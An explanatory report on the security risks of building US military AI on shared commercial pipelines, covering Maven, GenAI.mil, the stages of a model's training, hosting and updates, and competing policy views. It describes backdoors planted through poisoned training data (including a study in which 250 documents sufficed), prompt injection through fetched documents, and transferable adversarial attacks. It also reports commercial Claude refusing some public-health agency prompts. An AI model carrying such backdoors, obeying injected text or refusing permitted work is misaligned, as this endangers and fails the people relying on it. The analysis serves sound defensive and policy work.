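# Security trade-offs when military AI is developed on shared commercial pipelines

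## How a commercial AI model becomes a military one

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on foundation models, and the companies behind them sell mostly to civilians. Armed forces also want AI that can summarise reports, write code, search records and plan supply. Few of them could match the companies' spending on computers and staff, so they increasingly buy a version of the commercial product. The data, code, computers, staff and training runs behind both the commercial and military versions form a shared pipeline.

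Building military AI on a shared commercial pipeline gives armed forces capable software quickly, along with fixes for faults that civilian customers encountered first. It also allows a mistake or an attack at the supplier to spread to military systems. How far it can spread depends on which parts of the pipeline the commercial and military versions share, and on who controls each part. The fullest public record comes from the United States, where the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) moved quickly to commercial models in 2025 and 2026.

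### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The move began with images in 2017, when Pentagon leaders launched Project Maven to have software detect, tag and track objects and people in drone and satellite surveillance footage. Until then, analysts had watched the footage by eye for up to sixteen hours a day. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that most of the work was split around 2022 between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The agency made its share a program of record, which has a settled place in the budget, in November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023).

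"Maven" now usually means the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. It puts intelligence reports, video, maps and troop locations on one screen, and lets a user go from spotting a target to choosing a weapon for it without changing systems. The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for it in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make this platform a program of record too, by the end of September. Neither Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, nor Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, both writing in October, mentions whether they met that deadline. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a Pentagon official told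 a conference the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Since 1 October a new licence has opened it to every Marine Corps command.

Official descriptions of Maven leave its ownership unclear. In the message that Vincent quotes, the Marine Corps calls it a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" that contains the Pentagon's own data and interfaces. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product" when he demonstrated it in March. Most likely, the government owns the data and the connections to its other systems, while Palantir owns the code and rents it out, since the Marine Corps would hardly need a licence for software that the government owned outright. A project that started inside the Pentagon therefore now depends on a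 company's product, which in turn depends on products from other companies. Palantir's toolkit included Anthropic's Claude, for example.

Language models entered military use by a similar route. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts how Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to offer its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the contracts are for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task with several steps instead of answering a single question.

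That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but a dispute over terms of use had kept Claude off. Officials counted over 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These are the Pentagon's own figures, and the number of people who opened the tool is weak evidence of how much important work depends on it.

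Classified work needs a different kind of cloud. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified data, which is sensitive but not secret, and GenAI.mil's models are approved for level 5. Level 6 covers data up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring commercial AI to levels 6 and 7. The first release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now houses Grok) and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined within hours.

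A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were still settling the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not say how much the contracts were worth or when the models would become available. TechSpot noted that Reflection had not yet released any model.

### Training

Each of these products starts as a collection of text. A developer gathers web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, far more than its staff could read, and filters them by machine. The developer controls the filters, but strangers wrote most of the material, and anyone can publish a web page. This allows data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to teach the model behaviour the attacker wants, without having to break into any system.

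The behaviour could be a crude bias or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The commercial version would carry the same flaw, but if the trigger were a heading that staff officers type every day and civilians never do, even enormous public use would not reveal it. Training data can also be bad without an enemy tampering with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, lists among the undisputed facts that language models can reproduce mistaken judgements from their training data.

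Pre-training turns the collection of text into a model. For each fragment, the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next, and the training program computes −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is high and large when *p* is low. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that reduces this result, and repeats the process with the next batch of text until it has covered the collection. The weights make up the model, so anyone with a copy of them can run and alter it. The calculation does not depend on whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a planted passage affects the weights in the same way as an honest one.

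As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the military and commercial versions share all of pre-training. A separate run for one customer would cost a great deal and remove the main reason for buying commercially. Stanley's praise for GenAI.mil also suggests that the versions share this stage. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), he describes its contents as "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms", with the full user experience, inside a government environment. Pre-training presumably uses no classified material, since the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, as James Mazol, its deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said at the conference that Harper covered. The company and its cloud provider control everything during pre-training. An intruder or a disloyal employee could copy the weights or rewrite the training code,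 and the Pentagon would not be able to see either happen.

A freshly pre-trained model can only continue a text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and people's ratings of its replies, and teach it which requests to refuse. The military version can start to differ at this stage. A government customer might want a different version because the commercial one may refuse some of its requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had by then built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon had been using since March 2025, but the health agency did not have it. The court found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals malicious, and Anthropic worked with its partners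 to work around them.

Post-training uses much less data than pre-training, and fewer people handle it. An attacker would therefore need a way into the company, or into a contractor that writes and rates the examples, but each planted example would probably have more effect. If the examples were used only for the military version, only that version would be damaged. This separation would protect civilian users, but it would also leave the military without outside users who might find the fault and report it.

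### Testing, packaging and hosting

The developer and the Pentagon both test the resulting model, mostly for different things. The developer measures what the model can do and has staff attack it with adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause an error or unwanted action in a model that nobody has tampered with. A familiar example is a request worded to get past a refusal. Much of what the developer learns applies to both the commercial and military versions, so the Pentagon benefits from work the company was already doing.

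The Pentagon's tests lead to an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system on its networks. Getting it can take up to 18 months, and Stanley has said that officials are reviewing the process to speed it up. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the August launch, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Claude received approval for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and Anthropic separately obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court fairly describes the June approvals as cloud security certification. Such certification covers logins, encryption, logs and data handling, but does not include searching the weights for hidden behaviour.

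A backdoor with a rare trigger would pass any test that did not include the trigger. An attacker who obtained the test plan would know what to avoid, and the test results would show them which attacks work. Rushed development is another concern. A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop they suspected that the rush to put Maven together had probably left security flaws in it, but did not identify a particular flaw.

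Once a model has passed its tests, the developer packages its weights, which are large files, with the software that runs them, standing instructions and often filters that check inputs and outputs. The packages can differ even when the weights are closely related. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see and which cannot affect the model's answers. OpenAI's military version, ChatGPT Mil, launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features to follow. The Pentagon advertised it as a "familiar commercial experience".

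Someone who altered the model's files on their way from the developer to the Pentagon could change the military copy alone. The usual defence is a digital signature. The developer computes a short code from the files and signs it, and the recipient repeats the computation; a single altered weight would give a different code. A matching code proves that the files are the ones the developer signed, but it does not reveal tampering that happened before the signing.

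Anyone can download open-weight models, so the Pentagon can keep its own copy and change it without asking the supplier. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, and TechSpot says their appeal is the freedom to inspect and modify them for particular defence uses. Theft of the weights is not a concern, at least until the military has trained something of its own into them. But an adversary can download the same model and rehearse attacks on it at leisure.

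The package then goes to a cloud at the right impact level. Commercial companies also run much of this infrastructure. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing for the classified networks in the May agreements, so the Pentagon can use existing secure clouds. The developer may not control the running model at this stage. Anthropic delivered Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and those partners and the Pentagon controlled the running copies. An attacker who broke into the host could read officers' questions to the model, which may reveal more than its answers, or copy the model's weights.

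Mazol wants part of this hosting under firmer government control. In September 2026, the Pentagon was seeking money from Congress for a programme called AI Arsenal, which would pay for data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. These centres would also give the government somewhere to train models on classified data.

### Military data and updates

A general model lacks information about a particular army's stocks, units and procedures, which can be supplied in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, such as ten years of maintenance records, to suit it to a particular use. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training. It changes the weights, and because weights can retain traces of the text they were trained on, the new copy needs the same protection as the records. The second is to leave the weights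 unchanged and connect the model to a store of documents. Software finds the passages relevant to a question and places them in the input along with it.

Public descriptions of the American systems mostly fit the second method. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, said that the designers of GenAI.mil meant it to bring models to existing data. His office's data work spans some 800 sources. The Army's chatbot for recruiters likewise draws on a store of approved procedures. Fine-tuning on secrets is harder to arrange because of the shortage of secure computing that Mazol described.

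At this stage the Pentagon and its integrator (Palantir, for Maven) hold most of the control, and the military system shares little with the commercial product beyond the underlying model, so an attacker has different opportunities. Anyone who can get a document into the store can include an adversarial input in it, such as a line of text that the model treats as an instruction when the software fetches the page. Pentagon officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. Intelligence work takes in material that opponents wrote, so some of those pages may come from people with a motive to try this.

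Connecting a model to separate data sources also creates new secrets. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom, gives an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and its answer is an assessment of weak points that no single document contained. Lee's example is hypothetical and his company sells security products, but the reasoning holds. A spy with one stolen account could get that assessment by asking a single question, when it once required access to four systems and a week of an analyst's time.

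When the developer releases a new model, the process starts again. Civilian users get the new version as soon as the company switches it on. On an air-gapped network, which is separated from the internet and the supplier's systems, someone has to bring the files in and install them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified that his company cannot update Claude on such a system without the Pentagon's knowledge and action, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the court found it undisputed in August 2026 that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system.

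The Pentagon therefore decides when to install an update, at least on networks of that kind, but the developer still decides what the update contains. A poisoned update would be valuable to an attacker because it arrives with the supplier's signature and the customer installs it deliberately. Delaying updates is also risky, because a command that stays on last year's model keeps that model's weaknesses, and attackers will have had that time to study them on the commercial version.

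## Three views on where military AI should be built

A command that installs every update has to trust its supplier, but waiting leaves old weaknesses in place. People disagree about which is worse, and therefore about how much of the commercial pipeline armed forces should share. Pentagon officials want to build on suppliers' models and control them. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy group critical of the large technology companies, want to keep military models separate from commercial ones. Some defence analysts and the chip-maker Nvidia want the military to hold its own copies of open-weight models. A government can take more than one of these approaches, and the Pentagon, which mostly buys closed models, has started to try open-weight ones as well.

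### Build on suppliers' models and control them

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, set out the official case on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He writes that commercial innovation drives the race between armed forces and that private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI. The military contributes operational data from two decades of fighting, which he says no other military can replicate. Hegseth does not discuss the government training its own model, but his premises count against it, because the Pentagon would spend public money to copy what companies already do better, and would get the result later.

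Lateness matters to Hegseth because he expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future. He judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a model does and what its makers and users intend. He therefore accepts that the Pentagon will field some models that misbehave in ways that longer testing might have caught. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Michael also thinks that the Pentagon has long used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

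Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for troops to get the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares this target with the 18 months that Microsoft needed to put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on its Top Secret cloud.

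To meet it, officials have to remove what Hegseth calls "blockers", which include authorities to operate, testing and certification, contracting rules and limits on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

So far, security approval has partly kept its old pace. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the GenAI.mil portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker described as months of security testing. This is an imperfect test of the 30-day target, since a product's first approval should take longer than an update to one already on the network. But almost eight months after the memorandum, security reviewers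 could still delay a launch that the leadership wanted.

The case for speed also rests on wide use, which helps expose faults. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026), Michael says the number of federal employees using AI each month grew from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. If a fault spoiled one conversation in a million and each user had twenty conversations a month, the smaller group would encounter it once or twice a month and the larger group about thirty times. Civilian customers add many more chances to find it.

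This works for faults that appear at random and that users recognise, but it does little against a backdoor, which stays inactive until triggered. The Pentagon also learns little from office work on an unclassified portal about how the same model would behave in targeting, where there are fewer users and a wrong answer may look plausible until after the strike.

Michael has been the most outspoken official on control. In March 2026 he said he had reviewed AI contracts signed under the Biden administration and found dozens of restrictions on commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He said one ruled out planning any operation that might lead to explosions. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, he warned that if an operator broke the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an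 operation". Whether a supplier could do that depends on who runs the model. Michael concluded that no company should add its own policies to those Congress has passed, and he continued to buy commercial models.

The tools for keeping control are contracts, competition and some testing before release. Hegseth's memorandum requires any-lawful-use clauses, which stop a supplier from limiting lawful uses, and systems built from replaceable parts. Programme managers must publish enough about the connections between parts for another company to fit a new part without the original contractor's help. Michael told reporters in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, 2026), and he presented that month's agreements for classified networks as a way to secure "diversity of supply".

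Testing before release is newer and weaker. A White House order of June 2026 lets companies volunteer their systems for a Pentagon scan for software vulnerabilities before release. At the conference covered by Military Times, Michael said that companies whose models could serve as weapons might give the government 30 days to examine them, and that OpenAI, Google and even Anthropic thought this sensible. He said the government could then find weak points in systems such as electricity grids and public hospitals before an attacker with the same model did. Knowing what weak points a model can find is useful, but it is different from knowing whether someone has tampered with the model.

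Hegseth's comparison of risks is hard to assess because he makes a single comparison for all uses. Another day of testing is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm expected from the delay. For a tool that drafts leave forms, both harms are small, so releasing it quickly is reasonable. For software that proposes targets, a hidden fault could kill people, but so could delay if the method it replaces is slower or less accurate. In the memorandum, Hegseth asks for rapid updates at every level of the force but does not estimate either harm for any use.

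It does require measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect. None of these measurements shows how well a model resists tampering. An office that skipped a security test would score better on speed and no worse on usage or effect, at least until something went wrong.

### Keep military models separate

The case for separation starts with training data. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argues that what an AI system has learned is what makes it distinctive, since the mathematics behind foundation models is decades old and the chips are commercial products. In most military equipment, engineers write down what each part must do and can say where it came from. In a foundation model, the training data serves as the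 specification, and no engineer has read all of it.

Military and safety-critical engineering requires traceability, a documented record of everything that went into a system during development and manufacture. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models cannot meet this requirement. The people who wrote the web pages used in training and those who rate a model's answers are hard to trace, and a rater could deliberately give misleading scores to spoil the model's performance on a chosen subject. An attacker with access to the training process could even do damage by reordering legitimate training examples. The traceability argument does not depend on anyone having carried out such an attack, because a system fails the requirement if nobody can show that its supply of data and labour is clean.

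A shared pipeline also lets opponents practise their attacks. The commercial model underneath a military version is publicly available, as a download or through a paid service, so an attacker can develop adversarial inputs against it and then try them on the military copy. Khlaaf and colleagues write that researchers have persistently shown it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. If so, opponents could bypass whatever fine-tuning or safeguards the military adds. That is a strong claim to base on results from models of 2024 and earlier, but a weaker version would still support the argument, because an attack that transfers one time in ten is worth trying if the attacker can practise freely. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases".

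Their remaining argument concerns the use of personal data for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Companies train models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Armed forces can use this information to find people, much as advertisers use it to find customers. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Israel's Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy systems in Gaza as the precedent, since all three used personal data to help select targets. They acknowledge that none is a foundation model.

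An adversary might get at the personal data a model was trained on using only the model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues list three methods. In a membership attack, someone probes a model to learn whether a particular record was in its training data. In model inversion, they get the model to reproduce the training data itself. In model extraction, they collect enough of its answers to train a copy that behaves the same way. Deleting a record after training may not help, because research they cite found that an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a model to reconstruct exactly what the developer removed. Khlaaf and colleagues propose keeping personal data out of training.

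One of their examples supports a slightly different conclusion. Someone fitted facial recognition to a pair of smart glasses, used it to find web pages about strangers, and had a language model work out each person's name and job from those pages. A language model trained on no personal data could probably have done the same. Removing personal data from training data would therefore reduce what a model can reveal by itself, but would do much less to limit what an adversary can learn by connecting it to a search engine.

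Khlaaf and colleagues want both military AI and personal data kept separate from commercial models. A military that built its own model would separate only the military AI, because foreign intelligence services could still seek personal data by querying the commercial models that everyone else uses.

They also caution that a military-only model would still make the mistakes that neural networks make, and that an adversary who could observe its answers could still extract data from it. They conclude that insulating military AI "may be necessary", and they ask policymakers to assess whether anyone can develop a military foundation model without commercial sources, whether it would be more accurate, and whether it would protect intelligence better. They leave open the possibility that no foundation model can be secure enough for military use, in which case none should be built for that purpose.

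A government developer building a separate general language model would probably also have to train it on text from the open web, including the same planted pages, because a model of the commercial kind needs far more text than an armed force has in its files. Khlaaf and colleagues have a partial answer. They write that models built for one narrow military purpose can do better at that task than a general one and need less data, which makes it more realistic to keep a full record of that data. This approach suits recognising vehicles in images better than answering whatever a staff officer types.

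In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) turned from the models to the standards that officials use to accept them. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. Engineers in other dangerous fields state it as a number. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. For equipment that has to work on demand, engineers use safety integrity levels, which limit how often it may fail. Level 1 equipment may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and level 4 equipment at most once in 10,000.

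AI companies' tests do not produce numbers of this kind for a particular military use. A developer may report how a model scored on general puzzles, or that its staff tried to provoke harmful answers and then fixed the problems they found. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They say that AI companies use the engineers' terms without the substance behind them. For example, a safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Some companies now apply the term to claims that, for instance, a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure for how likely that is or for what would count as one.

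Small errors also build up when one system feeds another. Khlaaf and West point to the Israeli military's use of foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, even though such models are less accurate in Arabic. The results then inform later decisions. If three steps in a row are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time, which a general benchmark score for the first step would not show.

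Hegseth's memorandum, written after Khlaaf and West's paper, is a very clear example of what they oppose. They argue that people use a race with China to excuse lower standards, and that lower standards may be what puts the United States at a disadvantage, because opponents will exploit the weaknesses. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the things to speed past. Starr developed his thresholds during a nuclear arms race and saw no conflict between the two. Like Michael, Khlaaf and West object to leaving decisions to companies, but their concern is how much risk is acceptable, while his is what the military may do. They would give the decision to a broad public process, and he would give it to Congress and the Pentagon.

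The 2025 argument supports slower acceptance better than it supports separation. A government laboratory could build a military-only model, test it on general puzzles, and fail Khlaaf and West's standard completely, while a commercial model could in principle pass if someone tested it thoroughly for one use. Khlaaf and West do blame some supply-chain risk on the "lack of separation" between commercial and military models, but they rely mainly on the same attack research as in 2024 to support that claim.

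A defender of the Pentagon's strategy would also compare the AI with what it replaces. Tired analysts make mistakes, and a model that fails one time in fifty may be an improvement on them. Khlaaf and West reject this comparison because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to examine the kinds of error as well as the rate, but a weaker reason to ignore the human error rate, since a commander who refuses the software still has to rely on some other method.

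The drawback of this position is delay, and Khlaaf and West accept that agreeing on thresholds can take "years or decades". *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) makes a milder proposal. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, above all the data systems that models learn from. The government would still buy commercial technology where that saves money, but they say it must absorb the inefficiency and upfront cost of training its own experts.

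Toh and Mullins use history to answer the argument that commercial development is faster. From the late 1970s, American governments handed more and more weapons development to companies, believing competition would make innovation faster and cheaper. Defence budgets then fell after the Cold War, the companies merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not come down. They see the Maven Smart System as a repeat, since taxpayers funded its development and Palantir owns it. The parallel is imperfect, because AI companies have millions of civilian customers and would keep developing models if the Pentagon bought nothing. This makes commercial progress more durable than it was in fighter aircraft, but it also makes the Pentagon a smaller customer with less influence over what the companies build.

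Separation can also be partial. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September. Such tuning does not replace the commercial pre-training, which includes the untraceable web pages that worry Khlaaf and her colleagues most.

### Let the military hold open-weight models

The Pentagon might avoid both dependence on a supplier and the cost of training a model from scratch if it could keep a capable one on its own computers. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, by Masao Dahlgren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this case most fully. Dahlgren drew on interviews and on two private roundtables with officials, companies and researchers in the summer of 2024. Legislators were then considering limits on the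 release of open models, and he thought they were ignoring the effects on defence.

Dahlgren's main argument is about upkeep. A military model needs retuning as conditions change, sometimes with government data, and a closed supplier is unlikely to give a competitor its weights for that work. The Pentagon would then have only one possible contractor for as long as it used the model. Dahlgren compares this with aircraft, where a service that lacks the technical drawings cannot hold a competition for maintenance. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's for its new assault aircraft because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open, replaceable parts. With open weights, any qualified company could do the retuning, and having that option would help the Pentagon bargain with closed suppliers.

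Open weights also simplify security at the supplier's end. A model that runs on the Pentagon's own machines needs no connection to its developer, so the Pentagon may not have to certify the developer for access to a protected system. When the model behaves strangely, engineers can examine its internal workings, which is often necessary for a proper diagnosis. Their copy also doesn't change unless they change it. Dahlgren notes that closed models have changed in performance over time, and a customer who sees only the answers may struggle to find out why.

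Supporters of open models hope that many people examining a model will find its flaws sooner. Dahlgren points out that the American military already relies on this in ordinary software. Navy warships run operating systems derived from Linux, and AI-equipped F-16s use Kubernetes, a program maintained by companies and the wider public that manages other software. TechSpot took the inclusion of Nvidia and Reflection in the May agreements as a sign of a push toward open-source AI too. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents open source as long central to American technology leadership, and describes how Palantir is using the company's public Nemotron models in closed environments for American government agencies. Nvidia has a commercial reason to like this arrangement, since it sells the chips that all those separate copies need.

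Others have made the argument on political grounds in 2026. Roslyn Layton, a technology policy consultant, writes in Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) that software which shapes life-and-death decisions cannot be a black box in a country under the rule of law, and that officials, auditors and elected representatives must be able to examine it. She adds that China's open models are spreading because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and she fears that American institutions will lose influence if they rely mostly on closed ones. In July more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). Michael has described the Pentagon's own work with open models as "a new effort".

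An adversary gets the same weights, however, and can use them to train its own systems and rehearse attacks without a supplier watching. If the Pentagon announces which open model it uses, as it has with Nemotron, the adversary also knows which model to study. The comparison with Linux is only partly reassuring, because flaws in a model may be harder to repair. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in Linux by changing the faulty lines and releasing a patch. But a model's behaviour is spread over billions of weights, and further training that removes one weakness may leave a similar one in place, which would make finding flaws early less useful.

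Supporters reply that closed weights offer less protection than people think. Dahlgren observes that criminals misuse closed models too. Khlaaf and her colleagues, who want separation, partly agree. They consider the security benefit of withholding weights unproven, because attackers can extract data and copy behaviour through a model's answers, but they conclude that the military should avoid both open and closed models.

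Some of the reassurance in CSIS's 2024 paper is now out of date. Dahlgren wrote then that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers find software flaws, and that defenders might gain more from it than attackers. By June 2026, Michael was speaking of a category of "cyber weapons" that included Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model that the company had said could find ways to exploit software vulnerabilities. If an open model with similar abilities were released, the Pentagon could use it to check its own networks, but anyone else could also use it to attack them.

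Inspection is also limited in what it can reveal about a model's origins. Dahlgren calls a model open if its weights are widely available, though he notes that developers can release much more, including the training data and code, or somewhat less. With the weights alone, engineers can run as many tests as they like and watch what happens inside the model as it answers, but they cannot get a list of the pages it learned from or the people who rated its answers. An open-weight model with secret training data therefore fails the traceability requirement for the same reason as a closed one. The recipient has to take the developer's word for what went into the model, which matters more when the developer is a Chinese company than when it is Nvidia.

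Dahlgren does not claim that open models alone will make the defence market competitive. Training one takes huge amounts of data, expensive chips and scarce staff, so most of the good ones come from rich companies, which can stop releasing them. He calls his evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to measure the effect on costs. He compares performance using developers' self-reported scores on a single examination, a measure he describes as incomplete. A military that holds its own copy also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as watching for newly discovered attacks and retraining the model against them. This requires permanent staff, who would be the same people Toh and Mullins want the government to hire.

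### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, including who should decide how much risk is acceptable, but much of it is about facts that someone could find out.

One open question is how much capability the military would give up on each task by using a narrow model of its own or an open-weight model. The loss may be different for searching maintenance records than for planning a campaign. General benchmarks do not test these tasks, so they will not settle the question. The Pentagon could learn a good deal from a trial that compared several models using the same staff, documents and questions.

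Another question is how the benefits of delay compare with its drawbacks. The months of testing before ChatGPT's launch in August may help answer it. If the testers found serious faults, a 30-day deadline would have exposed soldiers to them. If they found almost nothing that OpenAI's own staff had missed, Hegseth's impatience looks more sensible, at least for unclassified office work.

The case for separation depends heavily on whether an attacker can tamper with commercial training data or post-training in a way that survives into the military copy, and whether the military would notice. If such attacks are practical and hard to detect, shared pre-training is a serious liability, and open weights help only to the extent that inspection can reveal the tampering. If ordinary fine-tuning and testing usually remove the effects of tampering, traceability matters less for security, though a regulator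 might still require it.

The value of keeping a model's weights secret also depends on how much an outsider can learn from its answers alone. If an adversary can recover training data and copy the model's behaviour through normal use, a supplier that keeps the weights secret protects little more than one that releases them openly. Secrecy is worthwhile if extraction is slow, expensive and incomplete, especially once the military has trained the model on its own data.

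Whether openness makes a model more secure depends on how the flaws that outside researchers find and developers repair compare with those that attackers find and keep secret. It also depends on the speed of repair. If the Pentagon takes a year to fix a public flaw on an isolated network, its opponents benefit from that flaw for most of the year.

The official strategy depends on whether a government can in fact control a model it did not build and does not own. A contract may permit every lawful use and still give the Pentagon no way to find out what changed in the latest version. Michael's remedy is to have another supplier ready. How well that works depends on how long a command would need to switch and whether the replacement has the same fault that prompted the switch.

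## Can tampering upstream reach a military model, and can it be found?

Each stage of a pipeline starts from the previous stage's output, so an early change reaches every later model unless a later step happens to undo it. Post-training adjusts the pre-trained weights without replacing them, the military version begins as a copy of the result, and any fine-tuning on military records begins from that copy. A military command that changes supplier to escape a fault may encounter the same fault again if both models were built from the same tampered material.

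Attackers can make such a change by planting text in the training data, altering the weights or the files that hold them, or tampering with the software packages that developers use to train and run models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampered code from tampered weights because they need different defences. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, and ordinary malware scanners can look for it. A backdoor in the weights contains no program for a scanner to recognise. The model learned its response to the trigger in the same way it learned grammar, and both are stored in the same weights.

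### Planted training data

For years, the size of the training data seemed to offer protection, because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) or the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

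The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 200. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to see the text breaking down.

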